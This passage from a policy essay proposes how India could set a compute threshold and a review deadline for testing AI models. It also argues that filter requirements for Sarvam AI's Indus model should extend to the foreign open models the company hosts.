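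India could exempt general-purpose models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations from testing, unless their makers built them for security or biology. A model with 5 billion parameters, all active, would need more than 3.3 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. The government could also promise an answer within three weeks and let the developer go ahead if the testers missed the deadline.

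The complaint that a rule tied to Indian subsidies would be unfair is harder to answer. Sarvam AI plans to run other companies' open models for Indian customers, and some of those are much more capable than its own. The rule would require testing of the weaker model but not the stronger one on the same service. That gap is defensible for weights that are already public, because an Indian test cannot change who has them and foreign institutes have tested several of the most capable. It is less defensible for the hosted service, where filters work. Any requirement for filters on Indus should therefore also apply to foreign models that Sarvam AI hosts.
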